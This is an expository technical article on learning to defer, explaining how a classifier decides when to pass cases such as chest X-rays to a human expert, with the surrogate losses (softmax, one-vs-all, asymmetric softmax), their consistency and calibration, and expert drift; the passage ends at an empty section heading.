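# Learning to Defer: Predicting Model and Human Errors to Decide Who Handles Each Case

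## What a deferral system decides and what it must predict

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for training a system that either answers an input itself or passes it to an expert, usually a human. Developers train the system on records of the expert's past answers so it can estimate, for each new input, whether it or the expert is more likely to be right. The standard setting is classification, where every input has one correct label from a fixed list. The standard measure of success is the share of inputs that get the correct label, whether from the system or the expert.

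A classifier (a program that assigns a label to an input) or a radiologist could check a chest X-ray for pneumonia. Hospitals already have reason to care which one does. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. It examines a workflow in which software signs off the films it classes as normal and radiologists read the rest. UK rules currently prohibit this because a human operator must sign every report. In Europe, a product called ChestLink has held a CE mark since March 2022, according to *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. ChestLink sorts films into "high-confidence normal" and everything else, and it can report without a radiologist.

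*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a division of labour might work. For a year, a commercial model read 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five UK National Health Service hospital sites, without its output affecting patients' care. The model labelled 20% of the films normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses. That would be a low rate of harm for a system that leaves the other 80% to radiologists. But the trial compared the model with the radiologists' own reports and sent disagreements to review, so a film that both misread would not have been found. The trial therefore gives little idea of how often the radiologists were wrong, which is information a deferral system needs.

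### The loss and the optimal rule

The training data for learning to defer are triples (x, y, m). For the X-ray, x is the image, y is the true label (say, the verdict of a panel of specialists) and m is the label one particular radiologist gave. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) sets up the problem with two functions. The classifier h takes x and returns one of K labels. The deferral rule r, which many papers call the rejector, takes x and returns 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers.

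The deferral rule's only input is the image x. The radiologist may also have the patient's history or an earlier scan, and so can outperform even the best possible classifier of the image. The rule must choose before the radiologist reads the image, so it cannot use the radiologist's answer m. The training data includes the expert's answers, but in use the rule has to rely on a prediction of how good the next answer will be.

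The quantity to minimize is the system's 0-1 loss:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all triples. For each input, only the term for whoever answers, the classifier or the expert, can be nonzero, and it equals 1 when that answer is wrong. So L is the system's error rate, and system accuracy is 1 − L.

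The best possible rule follows from looking at one input at a time. Suppose the classifier answers x. It does best by choosing the most probable label, and its chance of error is then one minus the highest class probability. Suppose instead the expert answers. The chance of error is one minus P(m=y|x), the expert accuracy on that input. With no restriction on the form of h and r, a choice made at one input has no effect on the loss at any other, so the lowest total comes from taking the smaller error everywhere. The system should defer exactly when

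P(m=y|x) ≥ max over k of P(y=k|x)

Mozannar and Sontag prove this. The left side depends only on whether the expert would be right, not on which wrong label the expert would choose. Predicting human error is therefore a yes-or-no problem, even when the task has a hundred classes.

A deferral cost c(x) accounts for the radiologist's time. Mozannar and Sontag add it to the expert's loss, and the same argument as before then says to defer when P(m=y|x) − c(x) is at least the highest class probability. The cost is in units of errors, so a hospital that sets it at 0.05 would accept five extra mistakes to save a hundred readings. A hospital that prefers to fix the radiologists' workload directly can fix coverage instead. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the films by the strength of the case for deferral and set the cutoff to give the coverage they wanted.

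The 0-1 loss counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equal errors, though the difference matters a good deal in medicine. In studies that Nash and colleagues review, software caught more than 99% of abnormal films, but at that sensitivity it correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows any penalty for each kind of error, but most of the theory concerns the 0-1 loss.

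### Chow's rule and its limits

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. C. K. Chow worked on them for character recognition in 1957. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative losses assigned to an error and a rejection. Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated the rule the same year in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*.

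If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when that probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only whether the probability exceeds 0.8 then matters, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the loss for abstaining may differ between inputs.

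The rule does not depend on who handles the rejected input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), divides the reasons for abstaining into two types: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Both types are defined by the model and its data. The survey mentions that a human might take over, but neither definition includes the human's accuracy.

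This omission is harmless when the expert has the same accuracy a on every input. If deferring adds a fixed penalty c to the loss, the optimal rule is to defer when the highest class probability is at most a − c, which is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 1 − a + c. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the name "learning to defer", proved more generally that the rejection and deferral objectives coincide for suitable penalties if the downstream decision-maker has the same loss on every example.

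They then argued that real decision-makers are not like this. Their example is a melanoma detection model that is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma. By Chow's reasoning, the model should pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Four chest X-rays with invented probabilities show how much the two rules' decisions can differ. The task is to say whether pneumonia is present, and there is no deferral cost.

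| Film | Highest class probability | Expert accuracy | Optimal deferral rule | Chow's rule with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear lungs, sharp image | 0.97 | 0.95 | Classifier answers | Classifier answers |
| B: faint shadow, blurred image | 0.65 | 0.55 | Classifier answers | Expert answers |
| C: shadow that the patient's notes explain | 0.85 | 0.96 | Expert answers | Classifier answers |
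| D: rare pattern the radiologist knows well | 0.60 | 0.90 | Expert answers | Expert answers |

The system should keep film B even though the classifier does little better than chance, because the radiologist does worse. It should defer on film C, where the classifier is fairly confident, because the radiologist has the notes and is right 96% of the time.

If the four films are equally common, the optimal rule gives a system accuracy of 87%. Chow's rule, at the same coverage of one half, gives 81.75%, which is better than the classifier alone (76.75%) but worse than the radiologist reading every film (84%). The best threshold on the classifier's confidence keeps only film A and reaches 84.5%. No such threshold can keep B and hand over C, because the classifier is more confident on C.

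Adding a penalty for deferral can change which cases go to the radiologist, but the decision rule is otherwise the same. With a penalty of 0.15, the radiologist's 0.96 on film C counts as 0.81, so the classifier keeps that film. Film D still goes to the radiologist, and coverage rises to three quarters.

### Three ways to build the rule

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, arrived at the same comparison from the economics of automation. They argued for choosing which cases to automate, whereas debates about replacing doctors treated automation as all or nothing. Their method ranks cases by a triage score, the expected human error minus the algorithm's expected error, and automates the cases with the highest scores. On photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, this did better than either doctors or the algorithm alone.

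A classifier's output provides a rough measure of its uncertainty. If the classifier gives a probability p for disease, the measure is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is near one half. Raghu and colleagues found no comparably natural measure for human error, so they trained a separate predictor for it. In practice, a developer doesn't know either column of probabilities in the table above and must estimate both from data. Published systems differ mainly in how they do this.

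One design, by Mozannar and Sontag, treats deferral as an additional class. A network for K labels then has K + 1 outputs, and the system defers when the extra output is at least as high as every class output. A single softmax loss trains all the outputs together, so the classifier can adapt to the expert. For example, it may sacrifice accuracy on a group of films that the radiologist reads well and use its limited capacity for the others.

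Confidence comparison, the approach of Raghu and colleagues, trains two models separately. One is an ordinary classifier that predicts y from x, and the other predicts from x whether m equals y. For each new input, the system compares the classifier's probability of being correct with the expert's and assigns the case to whichever has the higher probability. Both models are simple, and the developer can replace one without changing the other, which is useful when the expert changes. However, the classifier never learns to focus on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. The comparison also needs calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the classifier's predicted probability is 0.85 on films it gets right only 70% of the time, the classifier will keep some films that the radiologist is more likely to read correctly, even if the estimate of the radiologist's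 accuracy is perfect.

The simplest design defers on the model's uncertainty alone. Madras and colleagues describe a form of it for two-class problems, which defers when the classifier's score falls between a lower and an upper threshold. The developer can add the thresholds to an existing classifier and tune them on the whole system's results, so the expert's record affects only the two thresholds, if it has any effect at all. Mozannar and Sontag note that this design is a special case of confidence comparison in which the expert is equally good on everything. It can produce the decisions in the table's Chow column but not those in the optimal column. ChestLink, which sorts films by its own confidence that they are normal, also uses this design.

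### When the inputs or the expert change

All three designs learn from past data and then run on new data, which may differ in two ways. Input shift is a change in the inputs the system receives. A hospital might buy a new scanner or start serving an older population, and Nash and colleagues list patient demographics and imaging hardware among the factors that degrade a deployed model. Expert shift is a change in how accurate the expert is, or in who the expert is. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires over a working day. It cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly called healthy) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

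Under a pure input shift, the true probabilities for any particular film stay the same, and so does the right decision, but the system's estimates of those probabilities may be badly off because they come from films of another sort. Under expert shift, the right decision changes. If the radiologist's accuracy on film C drops from 0.96 to 0.80 by noon, the classifier, at 0.85, should now keep the film, but a rule trained on the morning's readings will still defer it. Mou and colleagues therefore index the expert's accuracy by time in the optimal rule and leave the classifier's side unchanged.

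Learning to defer therefore rests on two assumptions about the expert that the reject option does not need. The first is that expert accuracy can be predicted from x. P(m=y|x) always exists formally, as the expert's average accuracy over all cases that look like x, but whether it varies much with x, and whether a few thousand past readings would reveal that variation, are empirical questions. The expert's advantage often comes from information outside the image, and the image may not show when that information will help. If the estimate is nearly constant, the optimal rule reduces to Chow's threshold and modelling the expert brings no benefit. Madras and colleagues are optimistic, citing research that finds common trends in how decision-makers behave and suggesting that a model trained on some people's decisions could generalize to new people.

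The other assumption is that the expert's accuracy stays the same after deployment. Mou and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed this. Fatigue is one reason to doubt it, and another is that a deferral system changes the expert's job. The radiologists in the training data read every film, but after deployment they read only the ones the system sends them. Nash and colleagues worry that a list without normal films would be harder and more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal film may lose their sense of what one looks like. They suggest mixing some normal films back in at random.

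A change of this kind would also be hard to notice, because after deployment the expert's accuracy can be measured only on the cases the system defers, and only if somebody checks the answers. The direction of the change is uncertain too. Raghu and colleagues treat human error as a function of effort, and in their framework automating the easy cases lets doctors spend more time on the hard ones or get a second opinion. If they are right, the expert becomes more accurate after deployment, and a rule trained on the old readings will defer too little.

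## Theory: training the classifier and the deferral rule with one loss

Confidence comparison trains the classifier and the model of the expert separately. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a single objective for both. A neural network cannot learn from the system's 0-1 loss, which would be the obvious choice for that objective.

### Why the error count needs a stand-in

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a film shows pneumonia, and the network gives "pneumonia" a score of 1.0 and "no pneumonia" a score of 1.2. The answer is wrong, so the 0-1 loss is 1. Raising the pneumonia score to 1.1 would be progress, but the answer would still be wrong and the loss would still be 1. The loss changes only when the scores cross, and then it drops to 0 in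 one jump. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. No other known algorithm minimizes this loss efficiently in every case either, because the problem is NP-hard even in simple settings, as Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*.

Developers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. The difficulty is finding a surrogate whose minimum gives the right decisions, and the usual test for this is Bayes consistency. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if the functions that minimize its average over the true distribution, out of all possible functions, also minimize the 0-1 loss. In deferral, these functions pick the most probable label and follow the optimal deferral rule. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model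 that can represent any function, and a consistent loss can still do badly when these assumptions fail.

Before 2020, no loss for deferral with more than two classes was consistent. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained a classifier and a rejection function together on two-class problems, but in 2019 Ni and colleagues showed that the multiclass extensions of their losses could not be consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted the two-class loss to deferral, they could prove consistency only by weighting each input according to the expert's chance of error on it. Setting those weights therefore requires already knowing one of the two quantities the deferral rule needs.

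Madras and colleagues had used a different loss, which multiplies the classifier's log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label) by the predicted probability of not deferring, and the expert's loss by the predicted probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag wrote out a multiclass version and proved that it is not Bayes-consistent. At the optimum, the classifier's average log loss equals the entropy of the label distribution, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The system therefore defers when the entropy is at least the expert's chance of error, although the two quantities are in different units. Suppose the best label has probability 0.9 in a two-label problem and the radiologist is right 70% of the time. The entropy is 0.325 and the radiologist's chance of error is 0.30, so the system defers, which raises its error rate on such films from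 10% to 30%.

The mismatch also hurts training. A large network can reduce its log loss on the training data almost to zero, while the penalty for each recorded expert mistake stays fixed. In Mozannar and Sontag's image experiments, a system trained this way usually ended up never deferring.

### Deferral as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag first combine the classifier and the deferral rule into a single choice among K + 1 actions, which are predicting one of the K labels or deferring to the expert. On each training example, predicting the true label costs 0 and predicting any other label costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert was right on that example and 1 if the expert was wrong. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost minimizes the system's 0-1 loss, and learning to do this is a standard problem called cost-sensitive learning.

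The network then needs K + 1 scores, g_1 to g_K for the labels and g_⊥ for deferral. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Call the results s_1 to s_K and s_⊥. An ordinary classifier trains on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log s_y. Mozannar and Sontag generalize it by giving every action a weight:

L = − Σ over i of (max over j of c(j) − c(i)) · log s_i

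Here c(i) is the cost of action i, so the weight is the amount by which that action is cheaper than the most expensive one. The subtraction turns costs into rewards. Lowering the loss then means raising the outputs of the cheap actions. For a film that does show pneumonia, the numbers are:

| Action | Cost if the radiologist was right | Weight | Cost if the radiologist was wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
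| Answer "pneumonia" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer "no pneumonia" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true label always has weight 1, and deferral has weight 1 only when the expert was right. That leaves two terms:

L(x, y, m) = − log s_y − 1{m=y} · log s_⊥

This is the softmax surrogate loss. On a film the radiologist misread, only the label term remains, so training raises the true label's output and lowers all the others, including deferral. On a film the radiologist read correctly, both terms remain, and they conflict because s_y and s_⊥ cannot both approach one. The loss is then lowest when each is one half.

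An existing classifier needs only one more output and a few lines of code for the loss. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a separate network for the deferral score and saw identical results.

The same method can include a deferral cost c, but this has a side effect. When the radiologist errs, deferring costs 1 + c, the highest cost, so every wrong label gets a weight of c. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) reports that earlier work had traced poor classifier training to this extra weight.

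### Why the minimum is at the right decisions

The proof of consistency looks at one input x at a time. Write q_k for the probability P(y=k|x) of each label and a for the expert accuracy P(m=y|x). Averaging the loss over all the labels and expert answers that could occur at x gives

expected loss at x = − Σ over k of q_k · log s_k − a · log s_⊥

The label probabilities sum to one, so the weights on the logarithms sum to 1 + a. Dividing the whole expression by 1 + a does not move its minimum, and it turns the weights into a probability distribution over the K + 1 actions. What remains is the ordinary cross-entropy between that distribution and the network's outputs, and cross-entropy is smallest when the two are equal. At the optimum, then,

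s_k = q_k / (1 + a)  and  s_⊥ = a / (1 + a)

Mozannar and Sontag reach the same result by setting the derivatives to zero. This is enough because the loss is convex in the scores, so any point where the derivatives are all zero is a global minimum. Every output has the same denominator, so the outputs rank the actions exactly as the true probabilities do. The highest class output belongs to the most probable label, and s_⊥ is at least as high as every class output exactly when a is at least the highest class probability, which is the optimal deferral rule.

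If a film has a 0.7 probability of showing pneumonia and the radiologist is right on such films 90% of the time, the denominator is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.368 for pneumonia, 0.3/1.9 = 0.158 for no pneumonia and 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for deferral. Deferral is the highest, so the film goes to the radiologist. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the denominator would be 1.6, the outputs would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the classifier would answer.

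The proof holds even if the radiologist's mistakes depend on the true label or the radiologist sees more than the image, because the number a accounts for both.

Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, but this adds little to the main justification for the surrogate, which is the location of its minimum. If the system gets a film wrong, some other output was at least as high as s_y, so s_y is at most one half and −log s_y is at least 1 when the logarithm has base 2. A small average loss would therefore guarantee few errors, but the average is never small in practice because the loss on a film the expert read correctly is at least 2. If the expert is right more than half the time, the average is always above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

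### The weight alpha

On films the expert reads correctly, the softmax loss still asks the classifier to learn the label. That can waste capacity if the system is going to defer those films. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a number α that scales the label term on those examples:

L_α(x, y, m) = − (α · 1{m=y} + 1{m≠y}) · log s_y − 1{m=y} · log s_⊥

Setting α = 1 gives the original loss. With α below 1, training puts more weight on the films the radiologist gets wrong, and with α = 0 it ignores the labels of the films the radiologist gets right. A value above 1 discourages deferral.

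Repeating the averaging argument shows why consistency fails. Assume the radiologist's accuracy at x is the same whatever the true label is. The weight on label k changes from q_k to q_k · (1 − (1 − α)a), while the weight on deferral stays a, so the classifier's side of the comparison has an extra factor. Suppose the best label has probability 0.7 and the radiologist's accuracy is 0.6, so the classifier should answer. With α = 0.5, its side shrinks to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the system defers and its error rate on these films rises from 30% to 40%. Too large an α causes the opposite mistake. With α = 2 and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the classifier's side grows to 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33, and the system keeps a film it should defer. The factor equals 1 at every input only when α = 1. If the radiologist recognizes some labels better than others, the factor also differs between labels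 and can change which one the classifier picks.

Mozannar and Sontag state that the loss is not consistent when α ≠ 1, but they still tune α. Consistency assumes a model that can represent any function, and a classifier with limited capacity may gain more from specializing than it loses from a biased comparison. To avoid fully retraining for each value, they train with α = 1 on most of the data (e.g. 80%), then fine-tune on the rest with each candidate value from 0 to 10. They keep the value that gives the best system accuracy on separate validation data, along with a threshold on the gap between the deferral score and the highest class score.

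A well-chosen threshold cancels the extra factor exactly if the expert is equally accurate on every input, because the factor is then constant. But Chow's rule is already optimal for such an expert. When the expert's accuracy varies between inputs, so does the factor, and no single threshold can cancel it on all of them.

### Reading the expert's accuracy off the outputs

A deferral decision only requires knowing which output is highest. A hospital may want more than that, such as the chance that the radiologist will misread the film the system is about to send, so that it can ask for a second reader when the chance is high. The softmax loss appears to supply this number for free. At the optimum s_⊥ = a/(1 + a), and solving for a gives

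estimated expert accuracy = s_⊥ / (1 − s_⊥)

In the example above, 0.474/(1 − 0.474) recovers the radiologist's accuracy of 0.9. One minus that is a prediction of human error.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) tested whether the estimate is calibrated in a trained network, using the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups similar estimates, compares each group's average with how often the expert was right, and averages the differences.

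The formula can give an estimated accuracy above 1. At the exact optimum s_⊥ never exceeds one half, because the expert's accuracy cannot exceed 1. But a softmax output can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the estimate passes 1 as soon as s_⊥ passes one half. Verma and Nalisnick illustrate how odd the optimum is with a two-label problem in which the expert is perfect and the image carries no information about the label. The correct outputs are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferral, although one would expect a network to put nearly all the probability on deferral, since the classifier can only guess. They suggest that training may be finding solutions of the expected kind, which defer correctly but whose outputs no longer reflect the expert's accuracy.

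A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose the radiologist read two training films correctly, one with pneumonia and one without. A network that fits both closely might give the three scores (pneumonia, no pneumonia, defer) as 0, −6, 0 for the film with pneumonia and −6, 0, 0 for the other. For both films, s_⊥ is just under one half, as it should be. If a new film is ambiguous and its scores fall halfway between, at −3, −3, 0, the deferral output rises to 0.91, and the formula gives the radiologist's accuracy as about 1,000%.

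Verma and Nalisnick checked how often impossible values occur on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. The expert's true accuracy was never above 0.75, so s_⊥ should not have exceeded 0.43 on any image.

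Clipping the impossible values to 1 gives valid but inaccurate probabilities. The ECE was 7.58%, and the estimates tended to overstate the expert's accuracy. A clipped estimate implies that the radiologist cannot be wrong, which is a serious error on a case the radiologist may well misread. Using s_⊥ itself as the estimate is worse. When Verma and Nalisnick tried this with an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the ECE was 37.15%. This is close to the gap expected in theory, because at the exact optimum s_⊥ is 0.5 on the seven classes where the true accuracy is 1, so the average gap would be roughly 35 points even in a perfectly trained network.

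Verma and Nalisnick also knew of no general way to fix the estimate after training. Standard methods such as temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a constant fitted on held-out data, assume that the outputs are already in a valid range, and the softmax ties the deferral output to all the class outputs. Tuning α also distorts the estimate. When α is not 1, the formula gives a/(1 − (1 − α)a) for a true accuracy of a, even at the exact optimum. With α = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the estimate is 1.64.

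None of this contradicts the consistency proof, because a system can send the right films to the radiologist while badly misestimating how often the radiologist will err on them. The error matters when someone uses the estimate itself, for example to warn a doctor or to decide which deferred cases need a second opinion.

### One yes-or-no question per output

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to stop making the outputs share a total. Their one-vs-all loss keeps the same K + 1 scores but turns each into a separate yes-or-no problem: is the label 1, is it 2, and so on, and finally, is the expert right? With the logistic loss φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is small when z is large and positive, the loss on one example is

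L(x, y, m) = φ(g_y) + Σ over k ≠ y of φ(−g_k) + 1{m=y} · φ(g_⊥) + 1{m≠y} · φ(−g_⊥)

Training raises the score of the true label and lowers the scores of the other labels. It raises the deferral score if the expert was right and lowers it if the expert was wrong. The estimate of expert accuracy then needs no inversion:

estimated expert accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−g_⊥))

This is always between 0 and 1. The deferral rule is the same as before.

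The loss is also Bayes-consistent. With the logistic loss, the best score for a yes-or-no question is the log-odds of "yes", which is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". On the film with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and expert accuracy 0.9, the scores are 0.85, −0.85 and 2.20. Log-odds rise with probability, so the highest score marks the best action, and putting 2.20 into the formula returns the expert's accuracy of 0.9. Verma and Nalisnick's proof also covers other binary losses.

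On the CIFAR-10 task where the softmax estimate had an ECE of 7.58%, the one-vs-all estimate had an ECE of 3.01%. The advantage was smaller in the other simulations. With the expert who was perfect on seven classes, one-vs-all had an ECE of 1.68% and softmax 3.32%. When the training labels were random, the two were practically equal, at 2.05% and 2.07%.

They also tested the methods on diagnosing skin lesions from 10,015 images in seven categories. The expert was a second neural network that also received patient data such as age and gender, and was right 74% of the time. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true errors, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, was 8.02 for one-vs-all and 26.72 for softmax.

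The conditions in these tests were favorable because the expert in each was a program whose accuracy followed the same pattern on the test images as on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a network could predict that accuracy well just by recognizing which classes an image might belong to. The lower ECE there shows that the one-vs-all loss captures a learnable pattern more accurately, but not that a radiologist's errors have such a pattern or that the estimates of expert accuracy would remain reliable after a change of scanner.

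The one-vs-all loss gives valid estimates, but it has drawbacks for the classifier. The K separate yes-or-no probabilities need not sum to one, so the system gives a usable probability only for its top label. Verma and Nalisnick add that one-vs-all classifiers in general may perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare. They report, however, that the one-vs-all loss was at least as accurate as the softmax loss on images, text and skin lesions.

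### What causes the invalid estimates

Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax. Cao and colleagues replied that the cause is symmetry, by which they mean that the loss treats deferral as a class like any other. Their argument uses a general recipe for deferral losses. Take any multiclass loss φ, apply it to the true label, and when the expert is right apply it again as if "defer" were the true label:

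L(x, y, m) = φ(g, y) + 1{m=y} · φ(g, K + 1)

Here g stands for all K + 1 scores. Using cross-entropy for φ gives the softmax surrogate. Cao and colleagues call φ symmetric if relabelling the outputs does not change it, which is true of most common losses. They prove that with a symmetric φ, any formula that recovers the true probabilities at the optimum is either unbounded or a modified version of an unbounded one, such as the clipped estimate above.

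A symmetric loss can give out-of-range estimates because of the denominator 1 + a. With such a loss, the system can only learn K + 1 numbers that play the same role, so it learns the class probabilities and the expert accuracy all divided by 1 + a. But the K class probabilities sum to one, while the expert accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1 with no fixed relation to them. Undoing the division can therefore push the estimate of expert accuracy out of range. An ordinary one-vs-all loss has the same defect if it is used in the recipe unchanged, because when the expert is right, the label term lowers the deferral score and the deferral term raises it. Verma and Nalisnick's version removes the label term's effect on the deferral score, and Cao and colleagues credit its success to that asymmetry.

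If symmetry is the problem, a softmax can be made to work. Cao and colleagues keep an ordinary softmax over the K labels only, and use a different formula for the expert. Write e_k for exp(g_k) and e_⊥ for exp(g_⊥). Then

estimated probability of label k = e_k / (e_1 + … + e_K)

estimated expert accuracy = e_⊥ / (e_⊥ + e_1 + … + e_K − max over k of e_k)

The class estimates sum to one. The expert estimate cannot exceed 1, since its denominator contains its numerator plus something positive.

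Because the denominator leaves out the largest class term, comparing raw scores gives the same decision as comparing estimated probabilities. If e_⊥ equals the largest class term, the two cancel in the denominator, and the estimated expert accuracy equals the highest class probability. If e_⊥ is larger, the estimated expert accuracy is higher than that probability, and if e_⊥ is smaller, it is lower. In the running example, the values 0.7, 0.3 and 2.7 give class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert accuracy of 2.7/(2.7 + 0.3) = 0.9. The system defers because 2.7 is larger than 0.7, and comparing 0.9 with 0.7 gives the same result.

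The training loss is the cross-entropy of the class estimates plus a binary log loss for whether the expert was right. Each part is smallest at the true probabilities. The scores can reach both minima at once because, whatever the class probabilities, the deferral score can be set to give any expert accuracy between 0 and 1. The loss is therefore Bayes-consistent, and its estimates are valid probabilities during training as well as at the optimum.

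Cao and colleagues also show that imperfect training raises the system's error rate above the best possible one by at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. If the excess loss is 0.005, for instance, the error rate is at most 10 percentage points higher than the best possible. The same bound applies to the classifier's error rate on all inputs, including those it defers.

Their experiments compared four losses by the expected calibration error (ECE) of the expert-accuracy estimate, in percent. The estimates from the two symmetric losses were clipped at 1.

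| Task and expert | Softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all of Verma and Nalisnick | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated expert 94% accurate on 60 of 100 classes | 11.10 | 7.70 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, simulated expert 75% accurate on 60 of 100 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| Hate speech, answers from human annotators | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H (noisy photographs), answers from human annotators | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |

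The asymmetric softmax did best in all four rows, though its lead over Verma and Nalisnick's loss was small in two of them. With an expert 94% accurate on only 20 classes, their loss was slightly ahead. In theory, the symmetric one-vs-all loss should have the same defect as the softmax loss, yet on the two tasks with human annotators it was almost as well calibrated as the asymmetric version. Symmetry explains why impossible estimates can occur, but most of the softmax loss's extra error in this table seems to have another cause, perhaps that a softmax makes every output depend on all the others.

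Even the best method was off by 8 points on the noisy photographs. Predicting human error well requires valid probabilities, but when the data contain little information about where people go wrong, valid probabilities are all a loss function can guarantee.

### Which losses recent work builds on

The original softmax loss is still a common starting point, despite its calibration problem. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a system for medical image segmentation (outlining structures in a scan), describes it as commonly used and extends it with one deferral output per expert. Mou and colleagues also start from it and make only the deferral score depend on time. Their rule compares the deferral score with the class scores and never converts it into a probability, so estimates above 1 do not affect its decisions. The problem would return if a developer wanted to show the radiologist an estimate of their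 fatigue.

With several experts, the shared denominator becomes a larger problem. Liu and colleagues study the general recipe, which gives each correct expert its own term, so the denominator at the optimum is one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With three experts who are each right 90% of the time, it is 3.7, and class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shrink to outputs of 0.189 and 0.081. The more likely label still leads, but by about half the margin it had with one expert, and Liu and colleagues show that the classifier underfits as a result. Their fix stays within the recipe but rewards only one expert per example, the correct one with the highest score.

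Other recent papers use different losses. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) rewrites the deferral loss and replaces its yes-or-no terms with smooth functions to obtain realizable consistency, a guarantee for limited model classes. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied how deferral affects the people who receive the cases. They used a realizable-consistent loss, a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and confidence comparison, rather than the softmax surrogate, the one-vs-all loss or the asymmetric softmax.

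Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, go furthest in rejecting deferral as an extra class. They rate the asymmetric softmax as the best of the older losses at estimating the right quantities, but object that its class scores appear in the formula for the expert. A mistake in predicting the expert therefore also changes the class scores, and the effect can grow with the number of experts. They accept that the one-vs-all loss avoids this problem, but object that several of its class estimates can exceed 0.5 at once before training converges.

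Their own loss combines the two remedies. It uses a softmax over the labels alone and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. For one expert it is

L(x, y, m) = − log p_y − λ · [ 1{m=y} · log u + 1{m≠y} · log(1 − u) ]

where p_y is the softmax probability of the true label, u is the estimated expert accuracy and λ sets how fast the expert part learns relative to the classifier part. The system defers when u is higher than the highest class probability. At the optimum the class estimates and u equal the true probabilities, whatever the value of λ.

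This is very close to confidence comparison, the method that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve on. The difference is that the two predictors usually share the layers of the network that turn an image into features, and the expert's record can influence the classifier only through those layers. In one experiment, Montreuil and colleagues froze the shared layers and trained only the final outputs, which removes even that influence. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, this separation loses nothing, because the best classifier is the same with or without an expert. But Mozannar and Sontag argued for a single loss because real classifiers are limited and should use their capacity where the expert is weak. The losses that predict human error most cleanly give up much of that ability to adapt to the expert.

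## Theory: limited models and limited data

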